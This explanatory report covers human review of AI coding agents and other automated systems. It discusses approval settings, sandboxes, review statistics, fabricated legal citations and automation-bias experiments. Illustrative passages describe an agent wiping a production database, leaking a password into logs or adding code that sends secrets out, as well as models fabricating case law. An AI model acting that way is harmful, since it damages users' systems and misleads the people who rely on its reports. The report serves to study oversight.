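# Human review of AI agents' work: approval gates, review capacity and unreviewed output

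## What a person reviews when an AI agent works

In human review of AI agents' work, a person examines what an AI system does or produces and decides whether to accept it. An agent here is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Because an agent takes these actions itself, whereas a chatbot returns text for the user to act on, an organisation that uses an agent has to decide which steps a person reviews, when, and how closely.

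Most of the direct evidence on people supervising agents comes from software development, where programmers adopted agents early and already had a routine for checking one another's work before it went into use. Following one coding agent through a task is the easiest way to see what there is to review.

### One task, from instruction to release

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers download old invoices. The shop's software consists of source code (text files that programmers write and computers execute), stored with its history in a repository. A developer tells an AI agent to add a download button to the order page and follow the conventions of the rest of the site. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same example to show how much of an agent's work depends on things outside the AI model. Ordinary software around the model supplies the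 project's conventions, puts the steps in order, validates outputs and handles failures. A designer can also make this software pause the agent's work for human review.

The agent reads the relevant files, drafts a plan and then starts running commands. A command is a line of text that the computer carries out at once, and it may do anything from listing the files in a folder to deleting a database. Between commands, the agent edits files. It also runs automated tests, which are small programs that feed the code a known input and compare the result with the right answer. One test might create an order for two items, at £10 and £15, and fail unless the invoice comes to £25. Tests take seconds, but they cover only the cases that a person or an agent thought to include.

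The shop's main code has not changed yet. The agent has been working on a branch, a separate line of development, and saving its progress there in steps that programmers call commits. It now opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes held for review before it joins the main code. GitHub's *About pull requests*, from the company that hosts many such projects, lists what the reviewer finds there, including a description with room for discussion, the commits, the results of the automated checks, and the "diff", which shows what changed in each file. Merging the pull request makes those changes part of the main code. Release comes last, when the team puts the new version on the servers that customers use, which programmers call "production". Some teams release automatically after every merge, so for them the merge is the last point at which anyone can reject the changes before release.

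### Where a person can step in

The earliest opportunity for review comes before the agent starts, when someone sets its permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, separates two settings. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can reach the internet, and these limits hold even when nobody is watching. The approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. By default, Codex on a developer's own machine has no network access and can write only in the current project. It can usually edit files and run commands freely within those limits, but it needs permission to go beyond them. Internally, OpenAI (2026) adds rules that individual developers cannot override. These rules allow some internet addresses, block others and send unfamiliar ones for approval.

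The developer reviews the plan next. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the equivalent guide for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a plan mode in which the agent reads and explores but normally cannot edit the source code until the developer approves its proposal. If the agent's plan for the invoice feature would store a second copy of every customer's address, the developer can catch this while it is still easy to change. The developer can send the plan back or approve it, and approving it also involves choosing how much to review from then on. The developer can check each edit by hand or let the agent proceed in "auto mode", where a second AI model reviews actions in the developer's place.

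While an agent works, a person can approve its actions one at a time, usually by answering permission prompts. Claude Code's manual mode lets the agent read files without asking but prompts the user before most edits, commands and network connections. Manual mode used to be the general default, but *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) says it prevented users from starting a long task and walking away. On several of Anthropic's plans, sessions now start in auto mode instead, although Anthropic warns against treating it as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations.

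A person can also watch an agent while it works. GitHub gives users of its Copilot agent a panel where they can follow a session live, redirect the agent with a further instruction, or stop it. When Copilot hands part of a job to a second agent, the log collapses that agent's activity by default and shows only a short notice of its current work, according to GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026). Users can open the full record with one click, but they may miss it if they don't know to do so.

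A person also reviews the finished pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes two safeguards for this step. If a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count, so a colleague has to give one. The automated workflows that normally run on a pull request also wait until someone inspects the changes and presses a button, because those workflows may have access to secrets (passwords and access keys). Administrators can switch that wait off. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that since September 2026 administrators have been able to let an AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number. An approval therefore no longer proves that a person gave it, though the setting is off by default.

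An audit is the last chance to review an agent's work, and it depends on records that someone arranged to keep. Each commit by GitHub's agent names the agent as author and the person who started the task as co-author, and links to the session log so that a reviewer or auditor can find out why the change was made. Codex can export a log of approval decisions and tool results, but the export is off by default. An organisation that turns it on only after discovering a problem will not have exported logs from before then.

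### Actions and outputs

Software teams are used to checking work at the pull request. Even a careful review there covers only the agent's output, meaning what it leaves behind at the end, not the actions it took along the way.

In the invoice example, the agent might empty the table of past orders while building the feature, so that it can test from a clean start, but run the command on the shop's real database instead of a practice copy. It could then open a pull request with a download button and passing tests. Even a careful reviewer couldn't find the deletion there, because a diff compares files in the repository and the order table is not one of those files. Reviewers can miss leaked secrets for the same reason. If the agent prints the database password to a log that outsiders can read, the password may not appear anywhere in the finished code.

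Many of the actions that Anthropic lists as blocked by default in auto mode have this property. They include mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to production systems, printing a live password or key into the session's transcript, and commands that discard a developer's uncommitted edits. Those edits never entered the project's history, so a later comparison with that history won't show that they are missing.

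A developer could correctly approve every action an agent takes and still end up with a bad feature. Editing the order page and running the tests are harmless actions, but the resulting code might let a customer read a stranger's invoice by changing one digit in the web address. A reviewer would notice that fault only by reading the code as a whole or trying it out.

Reviewing code can prevent some harmful actions, because code contains instructions that run later. For example, a pull request may change the project's automation so that it sends a secret to an outside server the next time it runs. A reviewer who spots the change in the diff can prevent this. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the folder that holds these workflows.

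A person can review an agent's code after it is written, because the code can stay on its branch for a week without affecting customers, and a reviewer who dislikes it can close the pull request. A deletion takes effect when the command runs, so a person has to review a dangerous action before the agent takes it, unless a safeguard such as a sandbox or a backup makes the action harmless.

### In the loop, on the loop and afterwards

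Writers on AI oversight use stock phrases for these arrangements. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced the history of the phrases and found them in a variety of contexts and uses, so it helps to define them. With a human in the loop, the system waits at a step until a person decides. With a human on the loop, the system carries on while a person watches and can intervene. In an audit, a person examines the records after the event, which is too late to stop the action but can lead to a repair and to tighter limits for the next task.

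"In the loop", "on the loop" and "audit" each describe how a person reviews a single step, so one system can use all three. In the invoice example, a team might require a colleague's approval before the merge (in the loop), have the developer glance at the agent's progress (on the loop), and check the network records only if something goes wrong (audit). A supplier who promises "a human in the loop" therefore tells the buyer very little without specifying which step waits for a person's approval.

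A person on the loop, unlike one in the loop, must also be quick enough to notice trouble and act before the harm is done. This is realistic when an agent drifts from its instructions over half an hour, but not when a command finishes in a fraction of a second. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) therefore asks for checkpoints that require a person's approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also asks for regular audits of the human oversight, because people tend to go along with capable machines.

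### What developers do in practice

There is one fairly detailed account of how people actually use these tools, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used coding agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers sorted what they heard into four forms of oversight work.

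| Form of oversight work | What it consists of | What the developers described |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task | One kept a list of things the agent must never delete; another used the default settings and had barely looked at them |
| Co-planning | Working out the goal and the approach with the agent before it starts | Drafting plans together, cutting a large task into pieces that could be tested separately, writing the crucial few lines by hand |
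| Real-time monitoring | Watching the agent work and intervening when needed | Rare; a quick look at the log, or suspicion when a run went on unusually long |
| Post hoc review | Examining and correcting the output afterwards | The form they discussed most; it ranged from reading every line to a light look at a prototype |

The first two rows are more interesting because discussions of oversight tend to start when the agent produces something. These developers put effort into planning partly so that they have less to read later. A small task with an agreed design produces a small change, which is easier to check.

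Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues say confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk, and report that the other five described similar experiences. Still, the findings mostly describe one rich company with generous access to tools. The four categories also partly reflect the structure of the interviews, which covered in turn the time before, during and after an agent's run. Approval of single actions and audit by a security team are not separate categories, but different questions, or a few interviews with security staff, might well have made them so.

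The finding about live monitoring is probably the most dated. For production software, the participants mostly gave agents small jobs, which one participant said took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Developers don't need to watch jobs that short, because they can soon read the result. The researchers suggest this explanation and call for studies of longer tasks. Anthropic now recommends auto mode for longer tasks, where it matters much more whether the developer watches.

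### What a real review needs

At any of these points, a person can click "approve" without having reviewed anything. Approval is a real check only if the reviewer has enough information to judge the work, enough time to use that information, and the power to refuse.

The information a reviewer needs depends on what is under review. For a command, the reviewer has to know what it will affect and whether anyone can undo it. In the invoice case, the decision depends on which database the command will reach, and a prompt that shows only the command may omit that. For a pull request, the reviewer needs the original request as well as the diff to tell whether the code does what was asked. A record of the commands the agent ran and their results is better evidence than the agent's own explanation. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study estimated that the agent was wrong about its reasons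 about 10% of the time, and just as confident in those cases.

Reviewers run short of time partly because one task can need several reviews. When a developer asks the agent to fix a fault, the agent may also change other parts of the code, and two interviewees said they had to review everything again after each round. Unfamiliar code also takes longer to work with. One participant spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size in code an agent had written.

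A reviewer's power to refuse a change depends partly on settings. If a repository requires an approval before merging, a reviewer can stop the change by withholding approval. If it doesn't, the reviewer can only leave a comment, which the author may ignore. The power to refuse also depends on rank and deadlines. A junior developer may not have the power to reject a pull request if doing so would hold up a launch, even though the software allows it. Refusal also has to come before the agent acts. Someone who reads the log on Monday cannot refuse what the agent did on Friday, even with full information and plenty of time to review it.

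If any of these three conditions is missing, the review is likely to be nominal, meaning that a person records an approval without examining the work enough to judge it. In the project's history, a nominal review looks the same as a real one. A review can still be nominal when all three conditions are met, because a developer who has approved many harmless requests in a row may approve the next one by reflex.

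## What happens to agent work that nobody checks

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20,621 of 33,596 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub, or 61.4%, had no recorded review. All came from public projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like.

AI tools alone reviewed 7,625 of the other pull requests, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. So 5,350 pull requests, or 15.9% of the total, had any recorded human review. This share overstates how often somebody judged the code, because Duma and colleagues counted remarks such as "thanks" as human review, and 28% of the human comments were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a formatting fault.

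A missing review record does not prove that nobody read the code. A developer can read a diff, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues could not tell that developer from one who merged without looking, so they classed both as unreviewed. They also counted pull requests that nobody merged, and unmerged code rarely does any harm.

The low figure may have more to do with the projects than with the agents. In projects where the sample included requests from both agents and people, 30.1% of the agents' requests had some human review, compared with 30.8% of people's. Of the 23,980 agent requests in the other projects, about 10% had any human review. Many of those projects may have just one active developer, who has no colleague to write comments for.

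### Whether review is catching up

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to roughly 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for pull requests written by people.

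These results conflict less than they seem to, because Duma and colleagues calculated their figure as a share of all the pull requests that agents opened, whereas Agarwal and colleagues counted only those that developers merged. Duma and colleagues also used a dataset collected in 2025, so their result mostly covers the period in which Agarwal and colleagues found little review too.

The unreviewed rate also depends on how it is averaged. If one project merges 1,000 pull requests, all reviewed, and another merges two, both unreviewed, the pooled rate is 0.2%, but the average of the two projects' rates is 50%. The fall to 12% is a pooled figure. When Agarwal and colleagues gave every project equal weight and included the early months, they found that on average 34.5% of a project's merged agent requests had no human review, compared with 30.5% of those from people. The median project had a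 rate near zero in every month, so a minority of projects did most of the unreviewed merging.

The same averages show who did the reviewing:

| People who took part in the review | Agents' merged requests | People's merged requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

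Whether agents' work gets more independent review than people's depends on how one reads the second row. If the agent is the author, the developer who launched it is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent requests had independent review, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the agent is only a tool, the developer is reviewing their own work, and the figure for agents drops to 25.4%. Both readings are defensible, because the developer comes to the code fresh but also chose the task and may have misunderstood what the customer wanted. GitHub's rule against counting the requester's own approval follows the stricter reading.

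Other studies also find that one person usually handles an agent's work. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) reports that this was true of 88.7% of agent pull requests. Its categories assign at least one person to every request, so it must count something looser than a written review. Raida adds, in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests in three months still mostly relied on one reviewer. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers a later but much smaller sample of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026. No human other than the author had reviewed 44.3% of them.

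The trend inside companies may be less encouraging. *What Will Replace Pull Requests* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers' work. Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, across 22,000 developers, and reported a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without review. If that is an increase in their number and not their share of all pull requests, some of it reflects more code. Agarwal and colleagues studied only public projects, so their results don't rule out a rise inside companies. Reviewing more pull requests also doesn't guarantee careful reading, because some researchers have found that individual reviewers become more lenient with practice.

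Most unread code probably works. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with those from people, and found that developers reverted (undid) OpenAI Codex's about half as often as people's. Code from the five agents together was also less likely than people's to contain common signs of poor security. But both comparisons include agent code that people had read, and developers can revert a fault only after noticing it. *Who Finishes the Job* (Rahman and Shihab, 2026) found that developers change agent code less often than human code, but that the changes are more often corrections.

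### Invented cases in court

Court filings provide the longest public list of unchecked AI output. Much of that output came from chatbots or legal research tools, not from agents as this report defines them. It is still good evidence about review, because a lawyer who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist. If the case reaches the judge, the lawyer almost certainly didn't look it up.

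Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not cover all fake citations. An invented case that no court notices will not appear in it, so the total is a minimum.

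The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models, and doesn't think there are that many cases overall. The latest figures could still rise as he finds more decisions. Mistakes that are harder to spot, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't support, may also be missing from the count.

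In *Who Checks the Citations*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of early models' citations were false, compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They did not test 2026 models, which may well do better.

Even the lowest of these rates per citation can mean a high rate of briefs with false citations if lawyers check nothing. If a brief has 20 citations and each has an independent 1.23% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − 0.9877²⁰, or about 22%. At 6.57% per citation, it is about 74%. Real errors may cluster, which would change these results.

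Some errors are discovered sooner than others. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, two lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Avianca's lawyers told the court two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023, nearly four months after the filing. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the opposing lawyers learned of the fabrications in that case only after the court demanded an explanation. The court then refused to award them sanctions, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

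Penalties also vary widely. A lawyer in an Indiana case paid $6,000 after citing a different invented case in each of three briefs, according to Charlotin. In Alabama, a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 for the time the other side's lawyers had spent dealing with fabrications, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. The court also recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

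### Amazon's outages

The evidence about software outages is much more disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused two outages at the company's cloud division. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon said there had been one brief interruption, in December 2025, affecting a single cost-tracking service for customers in one of 39 regions. Amazon blamed "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls and denied that AI was the cause, but it also wrote that its remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Human error and missing review could both be part of the explanation, because misconfigured access controls can let a person or an agent make a change without the required approval.

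Larger outages followed on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents in a week, including a six-hour one in which customers could not check out or see prices. Another incident, on 2 March, produced about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. One change reached production without the full approval process, according to Kotak Neo, a brokerage site relaying a report on internal records.

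Roytburg writes that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of an internal document. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted those words before the meeting about the outages. The newspaper also reported a new sign-off rule. According to Techzine, the rule requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's permission before making AI-assisted changes.

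In its reply, Amazon rejects most of this account. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

The sign-off rule therefore remains a press report that Amazon denies. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, also describes a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. This report and Amazon's denial could both be true, since a rule for everyone who changes a critical system isn't specific to AI tools. We also can't calculate an error rate for AI-assisted changes from the incidents without knowing how many such changes caused no trouble.

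Amazon's own account still describes unchecked AI output. The engineer was involved and could have rejected the advice, but nobody seems to have checked it against a current source.

### Automated decisions before agents

Three older cases are better documented because investigators had years to examine them: Michigan's MiDAS, Australia's Robodebt and the claims system of the American health insurer Cigna. These systems were not agents, because they applied rules that people had set in advance.

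Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to decide which claimants had committed fraud. The state later reviewed decisions from October 2013 to August 2015, and Robert Charette reports the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2018). Of the 40,195 accusations that the computer made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had some involvement. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but involving a person clearly did not guarantee a sound check.

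Reading a few of the accusations would have been enough to discover the problem. At an 85% error rate, the chance that five randomly chosen accusations are all correct is 0.15⁵, or less than one in 10,000. Yet the agency continued for nearly two years. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their wages or tax refunds. The state later refunded money and agreed to a $20 million settlement.

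Robodebt, which the Australian government used to recover welfare payments, wrongly spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, the system would average their income to A$1,000 per fortnight. It would then treat them as having hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing.

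People complained publicly within months of the full launch in 2016, but the government did not abandon the method until November 2019. Many recipients had explained the fault by then, so a failure to discover it hardly accounts for the delay. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government cancelled or refunded the debts, paid A$112 million in compensation, and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

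Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that Cigna's software selected claims for denial and doctors approved the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. This is a clear case of nominal review, because no one can judge a medical claim in 1.2 seconds.

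Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, since the review came after treatment. The error rate is unknown. Patients could appeal a wrong denial, but ProPublica found that Cigna expected only about 5% of people to do so.

### The Maven strikes

Much less is established about Maven, the AI-enabled Palantir system that the American military used in the 2026 war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, November 2026) reported that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The reported pace averages at least one target every 86 seconds, but many people can work at once, so we can't tell from it how long anyone spent on each target.

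The cause of the school strike is still unconfirmed. Press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (*Outlook India*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, it would be wrong to treat the strike as a proven failure to review a machine's output.

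### How an unread fault spreads

When a hundred clerks work by hand, they make different mistakes, and a colleague will probably notice some of them. Robodebt made the same mistake whenever a person's income was uneven. Agents vary more from run to run than a formula does, but they can share a source of error. If the standing instructions for the online shop in the earlier example wrongly say that prices include tax, the agent may carry that mistake into the invoices, the refunds and the monthly accounts. An outdated wiki page can lead every agent that reads it to make the same mistake.

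Later work builds on the fault. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that in long plans early errors compound over every later step. In the shop, a second agent might use the wrong invoice totals to prepare a tax return, and a third might write tests that treat those totals as correct, so the tests pass. A developer who finds the original mistake has to correct the tax return and the tests as well, whereas the repair might have needed only one line if someone had read the first pull request.

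Courts face a similar danger, because if a judge relies on an invented case, the next lawyer can cite a genuine judgment that repeats the false law. The court in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* warned that undetected citation errors could lead to an outcome "unsupported by law". Judges have already made such mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a senior senator criticised two of them for publishing faulty rulings.

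The people who receive the work end up checking it. As Liu and colleagues point out, when the person filing a brief doesn't verify the citations, the job passes to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges. Some courts now blame opposing lawyers who miss fake citations, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*. Robodebt put a similar burden on welfare recipients, who had to find old payslips to show they did not owe the money.

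Waiting for complaints is a poor way to find faults, even leaving aside the harm it does. Each person sees only their own case and may take it for an isolated error, and most people stay silent. If 1,000 patients receive a wrong denial and 5% appeal, the insurer hears from 50. People have even less reason to report a mistake in their favour, so a shop that waits for complaints will hear from customers it overcharged but from very few it undercharged.

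## Why people accept wrong answers from machines

Even when a person took part in Michigan's fraud decisions, 44% of the accusations were wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied why people so often accept a machine's wrong answer when they could check it. Most of the machines in these experiments were much simpler than an AI agent, but the person had a similar job, which was to compare the machine's answer with other evidence and decide whether to accept it.

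### Commission, omission and complacency

People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the online shop uses an AI tool to review pull requests. If a developer deletes a security check because the tool wrongly described it as redundant, that is an error of commission. If the developer fixes three real faults the tool listed but overlooks a fourth that it missed, that is an error of omission. Omissions are harder to trace afterwards because there is no bad advice to point to.

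Automation bias is the tendency to make these errors instead of checking for oneself. Complacency is a closely related problem in which a person monitors a machine too little because it usually works. A developer who has stopped opening the diff is complacent even when the AI tool is right, although this does no harm until the tool is wrong. Researchers distinguish the two terms differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, attribute errors from wrong advice to automation bias and errors from missing advice to complacency. Others count both as automation bias, which is the more useful definition for review because a fault gets through either way.

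Trusting a reliable machine can be reasonable. Nobody needs to redo a calculator's sums by hand. But reasonable trust and complacency look the same to an observer, because in both cases the person approves quickly and is usually right. Trust is reasonable if the person checks enough, given how often the machine fails and how serious a missed failure would be.

People also follow a machine's wrong advice in different ways. Some never look at the other evidence. Some see that the evidence contradicts the machine but trust the machine more. Others look at the evidence but don't notice the contradiction. So a log showing that a reviewer opened the right file doesn't prove that the reviewer checked it.

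### The flight experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid on a simulated flight task. Eighty undergraduates had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. For half of the students, the aid announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions but that the map and gauges were always accurate, so the students could check the aid with a glance at the screen.

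The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid erred even more often when it gave a wrong instruction, following an average of 3.92 of the six, according to Skitka's *Automation*, the final report to NASA on this research. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

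Over all 100 events in the 1999 study, students with the aid made more correct responses than students without it, 88.7 compared with 83.7. The paper's abstract says that students without the aid outperformed those who had it, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. On those events, students with the aid made 5.6 correct responses, compared with 11.8 for the other group. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, they made 83.0, compared with 71.9. An organisation that looked only at total accuracy would have kept the aid, and that might have been the right decision unless the 12 events were the ones that cause aircraft to crash.

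The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so overconfidence in it doesn't explain the result. They knew it was fallible and still didn't check. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, although they reported this feeling afterwards and may have been describing what they had just done.

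These were students in a session of little more than an hour, with nothing at stake. Skitka reports that a companion study found automation bias in pilots too. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the machine for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and more often when a machine was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. This is discouraging for anyone supervising agents, because people often give a task to an agent so that they can do something else in the meantime.

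### Why agreeing can be sensible

Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 changes for the online shop, of which 950 are sound and 50 are faulty. The table compares three imaginary reviewers. The careful one catches 80% of the faulty changes but also rejects 6% of the sound ones.

| Reviewer | Faulty changes caught (of 50) | Sound changes rejected (of 950) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
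| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 1 | 19 | 932 |
| Reads carefully | 40 | 57 | 933 |

The reviewer who approves everything makes the most correct decisions but catches no faults. The one who rejects 20 changes at random makes almost the same number of correct decisions as the careful reader but lets through 49 of the 50 faults. That number is therefore almost useless for judging how well a reviewer stops faults.

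The careful reviewer also gets discouraging feedback, because 57 of the 97 changes they reject are fine. The agent is therefore usually right when the two disagree. A reviewer who learns this from experience may start to defer, which will raise their score. The pressure to defer grows as agents improve. If the agent is right 99% of the time and the reviewer is just as careful as before, about 88% of the rejections will be mistaken.

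Whether deferring is sensible depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At 95% reliability, the careful reviewer prevents 40 faults but makes 57 needless rejections. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, that is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a needless rejection. For invoices it almost certainly does, since a needless rejection may take ten minutes to sort out and a wrong tax calculation could take days. For the wording of a photo caption, approving everything may well be the better policy.

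### Doctors given wrong advice

In medical studies, the errors that researchers plant are closer to the ones that professionals meet at work. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from a simulated AI system, which the radiologists believed was a real new product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

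| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did much better than the others, but they still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The table somewhat overstates the harm, because good suggestions probably helped the radiologists in the middle column. Isolating the harm requires knowing how the same radiologists would have done without suggestions.

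In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, one or two unusual people could account for the difference between the groups.

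Written advice from a language model can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

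Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so these averages probably understate the effect on a physician who read a wrong answer. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

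### When people reject good advice

Not every study finds automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They tested whether people would follow a prediction despite warning signs from other sources. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's.

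In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether the adviser was a person or a machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. This pattern did not reappear among the civil servants, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made Dutch officials more wary.

These results are only partly reassuring, because a person who trusts algorithms and human experts equally may still trust both too much. A wrong approval does the same damage whichever source the reviewer relied on. But the experiments count against the idea that people defer to machines simply because they are machines. They also suggest that reviewers may be more sceptical in some cases than in others, so that only some customers or claimants get a real check.

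People can also be too reluctant to accept a machine's advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. A similar reluctance may have affected the 50 American physicians studied in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on a set of written cases and those without it scored 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls these results "sobering" for supporters of human–AI collaboration. Some physicians may have rejected correct answers, but others may have asked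 the model poor questions.

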